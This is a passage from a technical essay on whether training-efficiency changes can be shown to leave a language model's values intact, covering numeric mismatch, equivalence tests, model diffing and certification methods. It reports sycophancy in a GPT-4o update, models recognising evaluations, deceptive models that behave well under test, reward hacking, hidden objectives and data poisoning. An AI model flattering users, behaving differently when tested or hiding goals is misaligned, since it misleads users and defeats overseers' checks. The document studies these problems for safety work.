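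Training still failed when the researchers stopped processing attention in blocks, so that step, the one that needed a proof, was not the cause. They fixed the problem by changing the number subtracted from the scores when the top scores tied. They used at least twice the largest score if it was positive, or zero if it was negative, which kept every weight below 1. The original and fixed versions are identical in exact arithmetic, so a proof about outputs can't show which one will fail in training. The analysis covers only GPT-2 models, and the failure was easy to notice because the loss exploded, whereas a smaller bias could shift a model without an obvious sign.

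### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable because the generator that writes the answers and the trainer that computes the updates are separate programs running the same model. They should assign the same probability to every token, but their probabilities can differ because they use different code and sometimes different number formats.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model solving a maths problem. The generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the trainer's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break. Such disagreements are rare, and the generator and trainer match closely on most tokens. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch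 in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a small error can send a token to different experts.

It is natural to expect small errors like these to average out. Marek and Ryabinin showed why they don't. The update for a token is its reward $R$ times its *score* $s$, the direction that makes the token more likely. If $q$ stands for the generator's probabilities, the average update is

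$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The signal depends on which tokens earned more reward, while the drift depends only on the average reward and is zero when the two programs agree. When they disagree, the drift pulls the trainer towards the generator if the average reward is positive and pushes the trainer away if the average is negative.

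Suppose the model chooses between two tokens that both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but rounding in the generator raises the first to 0.52. If the model's only weight is the log-odds of the first token, the scores (the gradients of the two log-probabilities) are +0.5 and −0.5. The average update is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the first token becomes more likely even though both earn the same reward. The developer then copies the new weights into the generator, where rounding adds the same bias again. With a learning rate of 1, the first token's probability reaches about 0.83 after 100 steps. If that token began a pleasing answer and the other an honest one, rounding alone would have made the model more likely to give the pleasing answer.

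Developers usually subtract the average reward for each question, which would remove the drift in this example. This doesn't remove drift in general, because partway through an answer the expected reward is often above or below that average.

The zero-mismatch study isolated the effect by comparing vLLM, a widely used generator, with one built to match the trainer bit for bit. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model's reward on its training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but kept improving and reached 0.753 with the matched generator. In a smaller model, the mismatch distorted updates more for tokens in worse-than-average answers, so it wasn't uniform noise. In one version of the experiment, standard measures of how far the model had moved looked normal for about 700 steps while its performance was already falling.

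Low precision doesn't always do visible damage. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-weight model with an 8-bit generator, and training stayed stable for 800 steps without correction. When they also stored the generator's attention cache in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) come closest to testing the fresh-seed argument directly. They trained a 0.6-billion-weight model on a number game and measured how far its token probabilities deviated from those of normally trained models, on a scale where 1 is the usual gap between two independent normal runs.

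| Generator | Correction | Deviation at step 20 | Deviation at step 40 | Accuracy at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, current weights | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| 8-bit, current weights | None | 1.6 | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| 8-bit, current weights | Score centering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 46.5% |
| 16-bit, original weights | None | 178 | 345 | 0.2% |
| 16-bit, original weights | The team's own method | 0.9 | 1.9 | 31.7% |

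At step 20, the uncorrected 8-bit generator looked only slightly worse than a new seed, but by step 40 it no longer resembled one. Marek and Ryabinin's correction, score centering, removes the drift by subtracting the average score under the generator's probabilities (0.02 in the two-token example). With this correction, the 8-bit generator behaved as expected from the fresh-seed argument.

The last two rows cover a different shortcut, in which the generator keeps using old weights while the trainer is updated, so the mismatch grows with every update. The team's correction reduced the deviation to 1.9, but accuracy was still about 15 points below normal. A small deviation in token probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The generator in this test kept its original weights throughout, which is much harsher than normal practice. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating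 agents, allows a lag of at most four updates and uses score centering and a filter for extreme tokens.

All these experiments measured success at maths or number games, so nobody yet knows whether the mismatch changes a model's values. But the drift affects every token, including those that have nothing to do with getting the answer right.

### Deterministic training

Developers can also remove the mismatch at its source. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes varying results mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which varies with demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). Batch size can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed GPU processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the post points out that a GPU repeating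 the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

Batch-invariant software keeps the order of arithmetic operations the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model produced identical curves. Matching the generator to the trainer also requires both to use the same model code and low-level programs.

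This reduces speed. Summers and Dinneen lost about 15% by making their GPU library deterministic, and Marek and Ryabinin say that batch-invariant software uses GPUs less fully. Some developers choose partial remedies that lose less speed. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, such as recording which experts the generator used and making the trainer use the same ones. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than BF16. It also notes that correcting the gradient leaves a problem unsolved, because the corrections tune the weights for the trainer, but users get answers from the generator.

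Even if two attention programs are each deterministic, they can give different results from each other, and switching between them then always changes the trained model. Determinism does allow a quick check of any change that is supposed to be bitwise identical. The developer can run a few hundred training steps with each program and compare every weight. Without determinism, even two runs of the old program would produce different weights.

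### Spending the savings

Suppose a faster program cuts the time each training step takes by 20%. Any guarantee about the steps still applies if the developer runs the same number of steps and finishes sooner. But if the developer uses the saved time to train for 25% more steps (1/0.8 = 1.25), the guarantee doesn't cover the result.

Extra training steps can matter even when the arithmetic introduces no error. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, models learned most of the skill before any significant misalignment appeared. Extra steps also give a biased error longer to build up. In the two-token example, the first token's probability rises from 0.83 after 100 steps to about 0.92 after 200. Marek and Ryabinin suspect that researchers disagree about how dangerous a mild mismatch is because short runs end before the drift becomes visible. A developer who uses a low-precision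 generator to fit in more training steps therefore introduces a bias and also gives it more time to grow.

Saving memory can also change the training data. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation, but its memory use grows in proportion to the length of a text instead of the square of the length. This makes it practical to train on much longer documents, so the model learns from text it wouldn't otherwise have been trained on.

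In reinforcement learning, a developer can sample more answers per question when each one costs less to generate. If a model cheats in 2% of its answers, the chance of at least one cheating answer is 15% with eight samples and 48% with 32. Rare cheating is therefore more likely to be rewarded at least once, but each answer also counts for less in the average, so the net effect is hard to predict.

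### Which changes keep the guarantee

The table assumes that the developer keeps the number of steps, the data, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule as they were.

| Change | What carries over to training | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression, or recomputation with identical rounding | The same final model, bit for bit | The rest of training is deterministic |
| FlashAttention, or splitting a model over machines | The same final model in exact arithmetic, and the same spread of models in practice | Rounding errors are unbiased |
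| Exact speculative decoding for generating answers | The same spread of models | Rounding errors are unbiased, and speed doesn't affect which answers the trainer uses |
| A low-precision or outdated generator | Nothing, although corrections can bring the results close | None |
| Function-preserving growth | Only the outputs at the moment of growth | None |

If the rest of training isn't deterministic, lossless compression still preserves the spread of models, because it adds no errors of its own.

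Speculative decoding's guarantee carries over to training because the probability of each batch of answers is unchanged. Each possible update is therefore as likely as before, at every step of training. But speculative decoding saves more time on predictable text than on unusual text, so if the trainer uses whichever answers finish first, predictable answers will make up more of the training data. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend choosing batches in a way that doesn't depend on the answers. The software must also record the large model's probabilities, which determine the text, rather than the draft model's.

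Only the guarantee in the first row holds fully on real hardware, and a developer can confirm it by comparing bits. The guarantees in the second and third rows depend on rounding errors being unbiased. A proof in exact arithmetic can't establish that, so the developer has to test for it.

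## Can testing show that a change left values alone?

Where no proof applies, a developer can test models from the old and new pipelines and compare their behaviour. Suppose each model gives 200 answers, and the old one lies in 10 of them (5%) while the new one lies in 16 (8%). A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.22, which most researchers would report as no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so the new model could be lying more than twice as often.

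A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and the developer looks for evidence against it. A small test rarely provides such evidence, so the less testing a developer does, the more easily a harmful change passes.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true change is at least as large as a margin, $m$, that the developer chooses. The new model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. Medical researchers use these tests to check whether a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one (Lakens, 2016), which is much like checking an efficiency change.

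In the usual version, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change, and the model passes if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The interval in the example runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the new model fails for any margin below 7. Failing means only that the developer hasn't yet shown that the model's values stayed the same, not that they changed.

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), for example, uses a margin of 0.3 rating points, smaller than any difference the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot tests. Choosing a margin in advance is rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin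 stated in advance.

The developer also has to choose the model before testing. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that a guarantee for one chosen model can fail if the developer uses the same test data to search through several models. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%.

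### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 5% of its answers, and a developer wants to show that a change moved this rate by less than one percentage point. If the models before and after the change each give $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the difference between their rates is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is 0.05.

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. If the true rate hasn't changed, the measured difference also has a 90% chance of falling within 1.645 standard errors of zero. The test therefore has a 90% chance of passing (its power) when twice this distance fits inside the margin:

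$$2 \times 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} \le m$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge 2p(1-p)\left(\frac{3.29}{m}\right)^2 = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times \left(\frac{3.29}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 10{,}300$$

answers from each model. Halving the margin to half a point raises this to about 41,000. The developer would also need more answers if the rate really had moved slightly, because less of the margin would be left to absorb the noise.

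A model tends to answer similar questions similarly, so its answers are rarely independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings and found that the similarity between answers could triple the variance of a comparison. The developer would then need about 31,000 answers instead of 10,300. Asking the same few questions repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. A small set of questions can also create a false difference, like the gap between learning-rate schedules that nearly vanished when researchers asked more questions.

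Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The share of prompts on which only one model shows the behaviour then replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula. If this share is 2%, about 2,200 prompts are enough.

Requiring individual answers to match would be stricter, but even an unchanged model can fail that test. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) developed a way to certify that an update changed few decisions outside a region the developer declared in advance. For an efficiency change, the developer would declare no such region. With suitable training, some updates passed at a 5% limit on multiple-choice questions, after a few hundred to a few thousand prompts. No update passed in open-ended chat, where grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21% of the original model's replies. Comparing how often each model lies avoids this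 problem, because individual replies don't have to match.

Testing can miss rare behaviour. If a model shows some behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so finding no cases in 30,000 answers limits the rate to about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers ten million similar requests a day could still produce 1,000 cases daily.

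In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts, which let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. Such a forecast could warn a developer about rare failures, but it relies on the trend continuing.

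### How many training runs a test needs

Comparing ten thousand answers from two models can show that those models behave similarly, but not that the change would be safe if the developer trained again. In the maze experiments, agents trained the same way except for the random seed pursued different goals, so a change could preserve the model's values in one run and alter them in the next.

Suppose the old pipeline never produces a model with bad values, the changed pipeline produces one in one run out of ten, and the developer's tests always detect bad values. The chance that $n$ independent runs of the changed pipeline are all clean is $0.9^n$. This is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29, so the developer needs 29 clean runs to rule out such a change at the 5% level. If each run cost as much as the large Olmo model, the 29 runs would cost about $80 million.

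Frontier developers usually can't test a change across several full-size training runs, because they do only one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, describe training a full-scale model for each candidate dataset as "prohibitively expensive". If a single run shows no harm to the model's values, that rules out, at the 5% significance level, only changes that would cause harm in more than 95% of runs. Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't lower that 95% threshold.

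The developer can still test the finished model thoroughly, which may be enough to decide whether to release it. But good results for one model don't show that the change will leave values alone in other training runs, so the developer would have to test again after the next one.

### Small models as substitutes

Doing 29 runs is practical if the models are small, but developers then have to assume that a large model would respond to the change the same way. Most research on this assumption concerns loss and benchmark scores.

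Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets by training a model with 125 million weights on each. A slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. When they used a very small learning rate, the ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with a billion weights. A small learning rate may not solve the problem for values, because lowering the rate can itself change them. When Schreiber and Goldstein lowered it for GPT-4o, most of the misalignment disappeared.

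Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are also fairly optimistic about predicting loss. They found predictable trends in models as small as 4 million weights, but only after trying about 256 combinations of training settings at each size. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger models. Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

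The evidence on values is less encouraging. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested ways of building an aligned persona into a model from the start of pretraining. One recipe improved the misalignment score by 18.2 points over ordinary training in a model with 3 billion weights, but by only 2.2 points in one with 1.7 billion. Models of both sizes got better at resisting jailbreaks and following a written constitution, but only the larger ones changed which values they prioritized. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have missed most of the effect on values, even though the larger ones were less than twice the size.

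Other results also suggest that model size matters. Baines and colleagues found that documents about motives affected larger models but not a small one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) suggests that larger models may be more susceptible to emergent misalignment.

Larger models don't necessarily do worse on every measure, however. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) compiled published trends and found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic but better at judging their own confidence, while results on jailbreaks were mixed. Most of these comparisons covered only two to five model sizes.

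Canale also proved that trends measured on small models can be misleadingly reassuring when several problems grow at different rates. Suppose that fixing one problem takes $100\sqrt{N}$ units of effort in a model of size $N$, and fixing another takes $N$ units. At $N = 1$, the first problem accounts for 99% of the effort. At $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, the second accounts for 91%, though experiments on the smallest models would barely have detected it.

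Small training runs are more useful for finding harmful changes than for showing that a change is safe. If a new optimizer repeatedly makes small models dishonest, the developer has good reason to investigate before using it on a large one. But a large model trained with that optimizer may be dishonest even if the small ones stay honest.

### The values nobody tested

An equivalence test can't detect changes in behaviour it doesn't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that passed its tests but made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

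The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including behavioural ones, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive user results. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

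OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI meant this to alter how the model behaved, so it wasn't an efficiency change. But developers also combine efficiency changes, and testing each one separately can miss their joint effect. Even if the changes don't interact, ten that each raise a rate by 0.9 points would each fall within a one-point margin, but together they would raise it by 9 points.

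A test can also measure the right behaviour but miss a difference because it is run under the wrong conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions, three-quarters of them answered with harmful advice, and fine-tuned a copy only on correct advice. Kaplan then tested whether each model would turn down opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task required. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of acceptable answers were equivalent to within 3 points. With reasoning turned off, the rate for the model trained on harmful advice was 30 points lower than the other model's.

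In a related test, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the difference. Developers commonly turn off reasoning to save money, so a developer could certify a model with reasoning on and then expose the problem by turning it off. Kaplan tested only two small models. Differences between servers could shift the results by up to 3 points, which is far too little to explain the 30-point gap.

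Long tasks are another common gap in testing. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and others on a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Testing agents also takes a lot of running time. If each task took an hour, collecting 10,300 independent results would take 10,300 hours per model, and a developer would need to repeat this for every behaviour the tasks didn't cover.

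### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass any number of tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

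Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognize a test when asked. They didn't measure whether models noticed tests unprompted or changed their behaviour in response. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had different internal representations of test prompts and real prompts, but this doesn't show that the models acted on the difference.

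Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they sense they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. In Kaplan's experiments, behaviour didn't change more or less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

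A comparison of two models may still be accurate if both behave slightly better in tests than in use, by the same amount. But if an efficiency change makes the new model better at recognizing tests, it could get the same score as the old model while behaving worse in use. Prompts from real conversations would make the test harder to recognize, but the developer would have less control over which values it covers.

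### Comparing the insides of two models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations can miss differences they weren't designed to find. *Model diffing* means searching for systematic differences between two models without a fixed list of behaviours to check. Some methods use a language model to compare the two models' answers, while others compare the models' internal activity.

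*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. These probabilities can reveal a change that isn't apparent in the models' answers, even on text unrelated to the change. The method detected hidden objectives in fine-tuned models, including some cases where earlier methods had failed.

*Persona vectors* track particular traits. Researchers find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{h}'$ are the average activity before and after a change, the model has moved along it by

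$$s = v \cdot (\bar{h}' - \bar{h})$$

Kaplan used a closely related method on the Qwen models. When three-quarters of the training answers contained harmful advice, the power-seeking measurement moved 71% as far as it did when every answer contained it. The measurement therefore detected a change that the models' answers didn't show when reasoning was on.

The measurement also changed when the behaviour it was supposed to track had not worsened. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted it about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model more self-interested. Training with a new seed shifted some measurements by up to about a fifth of the full effect. A developer who required these measurements to stay the same would reject many harmless changes.

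False negatives are a bigger obstacle than false positives to certifying that nothing changed. Some methods compare two models by learning a shared dictionary of their internal features and looking for features that differ. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing versions of these methods aren't sensitive enough to recover the features behind subtle changes from fine-tuning. Even a method that found all ten planted changes in a test could be missing up to 26% of similar changes, at 95% confidence. Accidental changes may also be subtler than planted ones.

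A feature can also seem to be missing when it isn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, so a method may classify an old feature as new. It also warns that failing to find a feature in a model doesn't show that the model lacks representations that could produce the behaviour.

Most of these experiments compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Changing the optimizer or data mixture in pretraining means training a new model from scratch, and its internal features may not line up with the old model's even if the two behave alike. It would probably be harder to use diffing to separate a small change in values from the many other differences between the models.

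No published method has a known rate of missed value changes for this kind of comparison, so a clean result can't show that a change left values alone. Diffing is more useful for deciding what to test. For example, if it reveals an unexpected shift towards flattery, the developer can write questions about flattery and run an equivalence test on the answers.

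## Can value neutrality be proved for changes that alter the model?

Tests can miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure, and the proofs behind FlashAttention and speculative decoding work only because the outputs stay the same. A new data mixture or optimizer does change the outputs. To certify it as value-neutral, a developer would have to prove either that it can change the model only slightly or that it doesn't change the model's values.

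### Differential privacy

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. They add randomness to training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one record. The standard definition, which Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) give in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compares two datasets, $A$ and $B$, that differ in a single record. If $M(A)$ is the model that results from training on $A$, then for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

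$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(B) \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which the examples below set to zero.

This looks promising as a certificate because $S$ can be any set of models, such as all the models that hide their mistakes. The limit applies even if nobody can recognize such a model. It also covers the spread of models over repeated runs, as loose neutrality requires.

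Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and 5 in 100 training runs produce a model that hides its mistakes. If the developer replaces one record, that rate can rise to at most 5 × 2.72, or about 14 in 100. With two replacements the limit is about 37 in 100, and with three it reaches 100%, so it rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the honest models gives a slightly tighter limit for three replacements, because their share can't fall below 95 / 20.1, or about 5 in 100. With ten replacements the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the honest share could fall to about 4 in 100,000.

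Developers who change a data mixture replace millions of documents, so at this level of privacy the bound is too loose to be useful. Making $\epsilon$ much smaller doesn't solve the problem. To keep the factor below 1.1 for a million replaced records, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one ten-millionth. If the whole dataset had a million records, the same limit would hold after replacing all of them, so training would produce nearly the same distribution of models whatever the data contained, and the model couldn't learn from its data.

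Small data changes can have large effects. In the shipping game, replacing 164 fine-tuning examples reversed which motive a model acted on, so a bound that ruled out such effects would be wrong for ordinary training.

Private training also changes the model. It usually limits how much each example can contribute to an update and then adds noise. Sosnin and colleagues warn that this can introduce harmful biases, such as discriminatory effects. The guarantee compares one private run with another, so it does not cover the switch from ordinary to private training. A developer who made that switch to get the certificate might alter the model's values.

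### Bounds on the weights that training can reach

A different approach leaves the training procedure as it is and calculates how far a change in the data could move each weight. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* to protect models from attackers who tamper with training data. It has four steps:

1. Begin with the exact starting weights.
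2. At each training step, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that each weight could receive, given every allowed change to the data and every value the weights could have reached by then.
3. Widen the range of each weight to match.
4. After training, check whether every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to a particular question.

If all the models within the ranges give the same answer, no allowed change to the data could have altered it. If their answers differ, the developer can't tell whether such a change could have altered the answer, because the ranges may include models that training could never produce.

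The ranges can become far too wide. Suppose a model has one weight and learns the average of four numbers, all equal to 1. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway to the average at each step. If someone can change one of the four numbers by up to 0.4, the average lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

| Steps | True range of the weight | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |

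The second calculated range is too wide because the method combines the lowest possible weight with a gradient that only the highest possible weight could receive. After ten steps, the true range is still less than 0.2 wide, but the calculated range is more than 11 wide.

The method has nevertheless given useful guarantees for small networks. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicted household electricity use, the error bounds remained informative even when every training example could change by a limited amount. Sosnin and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer of a retinal scan classifier, in batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong.

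Computing these bounds typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The bigger obstacles to using them on larger models are that they loosen as networks get wider or deeper, and that they often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. They are especially loose for cross-entropy with many classes, as in language models.

Tighter calculations are possible but slow. *Abstract Gradient Training* describes a test on a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, one of which could have the wrong label. The original method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. Encoding all of training as a single optimization problem reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

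In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) find the worst possible effect of a data change instead of an upper limit on it. Their models had a single linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. With 100 examples, the solver could finish within an hour only if at most five labels were wrong.

All these certificates assume that the starting weights, data order and training settings are the same before and after the change. Each certificate therefore applies to one random seed and does not cover a new optimizer or learning rate.

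### Guarantees for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) brought this kind of guarantee to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Altering one training example affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote per token.

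Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for a token that begins a refusal, 20 for one that begins a differently worded refusal, and 10 for one that begins a harmful answer. At least 25 examples would have to change for a different token to win, since 25 switched votes would produce a tie at 45. For the harmful token to win, at least 30 examples would have to change. Ghitu and Wicker call the first kind of guarantee *stability* and the second *validity*. Validity is closer to a guarantee about values, because it ignores harmless changes of wording.

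Researchers certified the validity of an agent's tool calls when up to 0.5% of the dataset could change. In models trained on preferences, they certified that up to eight tokens in a row would stay the same. These guarantees do apply to language models, but each covers a particular prompt, and certifying validity also requires the developer to specify the harmful output in advance. A new data mixture would alter examples in nearly every part of the dataset, so it could change nearly every vote.

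The method also makes inference more expensive, because every model in the vote has to run for every token. A developer who used it to certify a cheaper data mixture could easily spend more on the voting than the mixture saved.

### Hubinger's value-neutrality verification

In a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, Evan Hubinger (evhub) proposed a check with a similar name but a different purpose. He suggested splitting a model into an objective and an optimization procedure for pursuing it. A developer could then examine the objective separately, provided the procedure didn't favour some objectives over others.

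Let $f$ be the procedure and $Y$ a set of objectives. For an objective $y$, the procedure chooses a policy $f(y)$, and $V_y$ measures how well a policy serves that objective. Hubinger compared each result with a policy of doing nothing, called *no-op*, and took the standard deviation of the gains:

$$\text{neutrality}(f, Y) = \text{stdev}\big(\{V_y(f(y)) - V_y(\text{no-op}) : y \in Y\}\big)$$

A lower standard deviation means a more neutral procedure. If a procedure makes three objectives gain 5 each, the standard deviation is 0. If they gain 10, 5 and 0, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(25 + 0 + 25)/3}$, or about 4.1.

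Hubinger adapted the formula from a measure of an agent's impact, which averages the absolute sizes of such changes. His first version kept the absolute values, until the researcher Alex Turner pointed out that they hide whether an objective gains or loses. If one objective gains 5 and another loses 5, the absolute values are equal, so their standard deviation is 0 and the procedure looks perfectly neutral. The standard deviation of the signed changes is 5.

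The measure was meant to prevent an AI system from serving some human values better than others. Hubinger worried that easily specified values might win out over the rest, even if the system was trying to help. This concern is reasonable, but it is a separate question whether a change to training preserves the values a model has learned.

Suppose a change makes an honest model seek profit but leaves it equally good at planning for any goal. Its planning procedure would score a perfect 0 on Hubinger's test, although the model's values had changed. Now suppose the model plans better for profit than for honesty, and a faster number format changes neither its planning nor its values. The change is value-neutral in the sense used here, but the planning procedure fails the test before and after.

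Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that some goals can't be advanced at all. If $Y$ includes making paperclips and building perpetual motion machines, any competent procedure will help the first and do nothing for the second, so even a procedure that most people would call neutral will get a bad score. The commenter thought some form of normalization might fix this but wasn't sure how. Changing the units wouldn't help, since a gain of zero is zero in any units. A developer could remove impossible goals from the list, but would first need to know which ones are impossible.

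Another objection was that the objective and the procedure for pursuing it may not be separable, because a system that cares about one thing may develop skills that are useful only for that thing. Hubinger agreed that some procedures work better for some values, but he didn't think the problem was that bad. He had in mind procedures such as predicting which action will produce the most value and taking it. He would exclude procedures that work only for easily specified goals, or that train a new agent which might pursue a simple proxy instead of the intended goal.

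This reply shows what a neutral procedure could look like, but it doesn't show that a trained network contains one. The usual training doesn't require a language model to store its goals separately from its planning skills. One commenter also doubted whether neutrality can be defined without reference to an environment. For example, a procedure that plans five steps ahead could serve every goal equally well in a small maze, but in a large one it would favour nearby goals.

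The most serious objection was that a deceptive model with hidden goals might produce whatever output scores well, then behave differently in use. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model, not to its outputs. He accepted that a model could still manipulate the check if it cared about consequences beyond its immediate task, and said that the developer would need a separate guarantee that it didn't. Such a guarantee is also hard to establish.

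Hubinger also listed work that remained to be done. Using the formula requires a set of every value people care about and the expected results of each policy in situations the developer can't sample in advance. He presented the formula as a starting point for research, and it's better understood that way than as a test a developer could run on a language model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

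A general method for proving value neutrality may not exist even in principle. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a particular word. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. "Never gives a dishonest answer" would be such a property if someone could define it precisely, and so would "gives the same answers as this other program".

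It follows that nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. But the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one Dao's team gave for FlashAttention. It also allows a cautious checker that never approves a harmful change but is sometimes inconclusive about a safe one. The bounds on reachable weights work this way. It is hard to make such a checker approve enough changes to be useful.

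Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single model with a fixed context length, because such a model can receive only a finite number of prompts, and in principle someone could try them all. In practice this is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The theorem can become relevant if the model acts as an agent with unlimited external storage.

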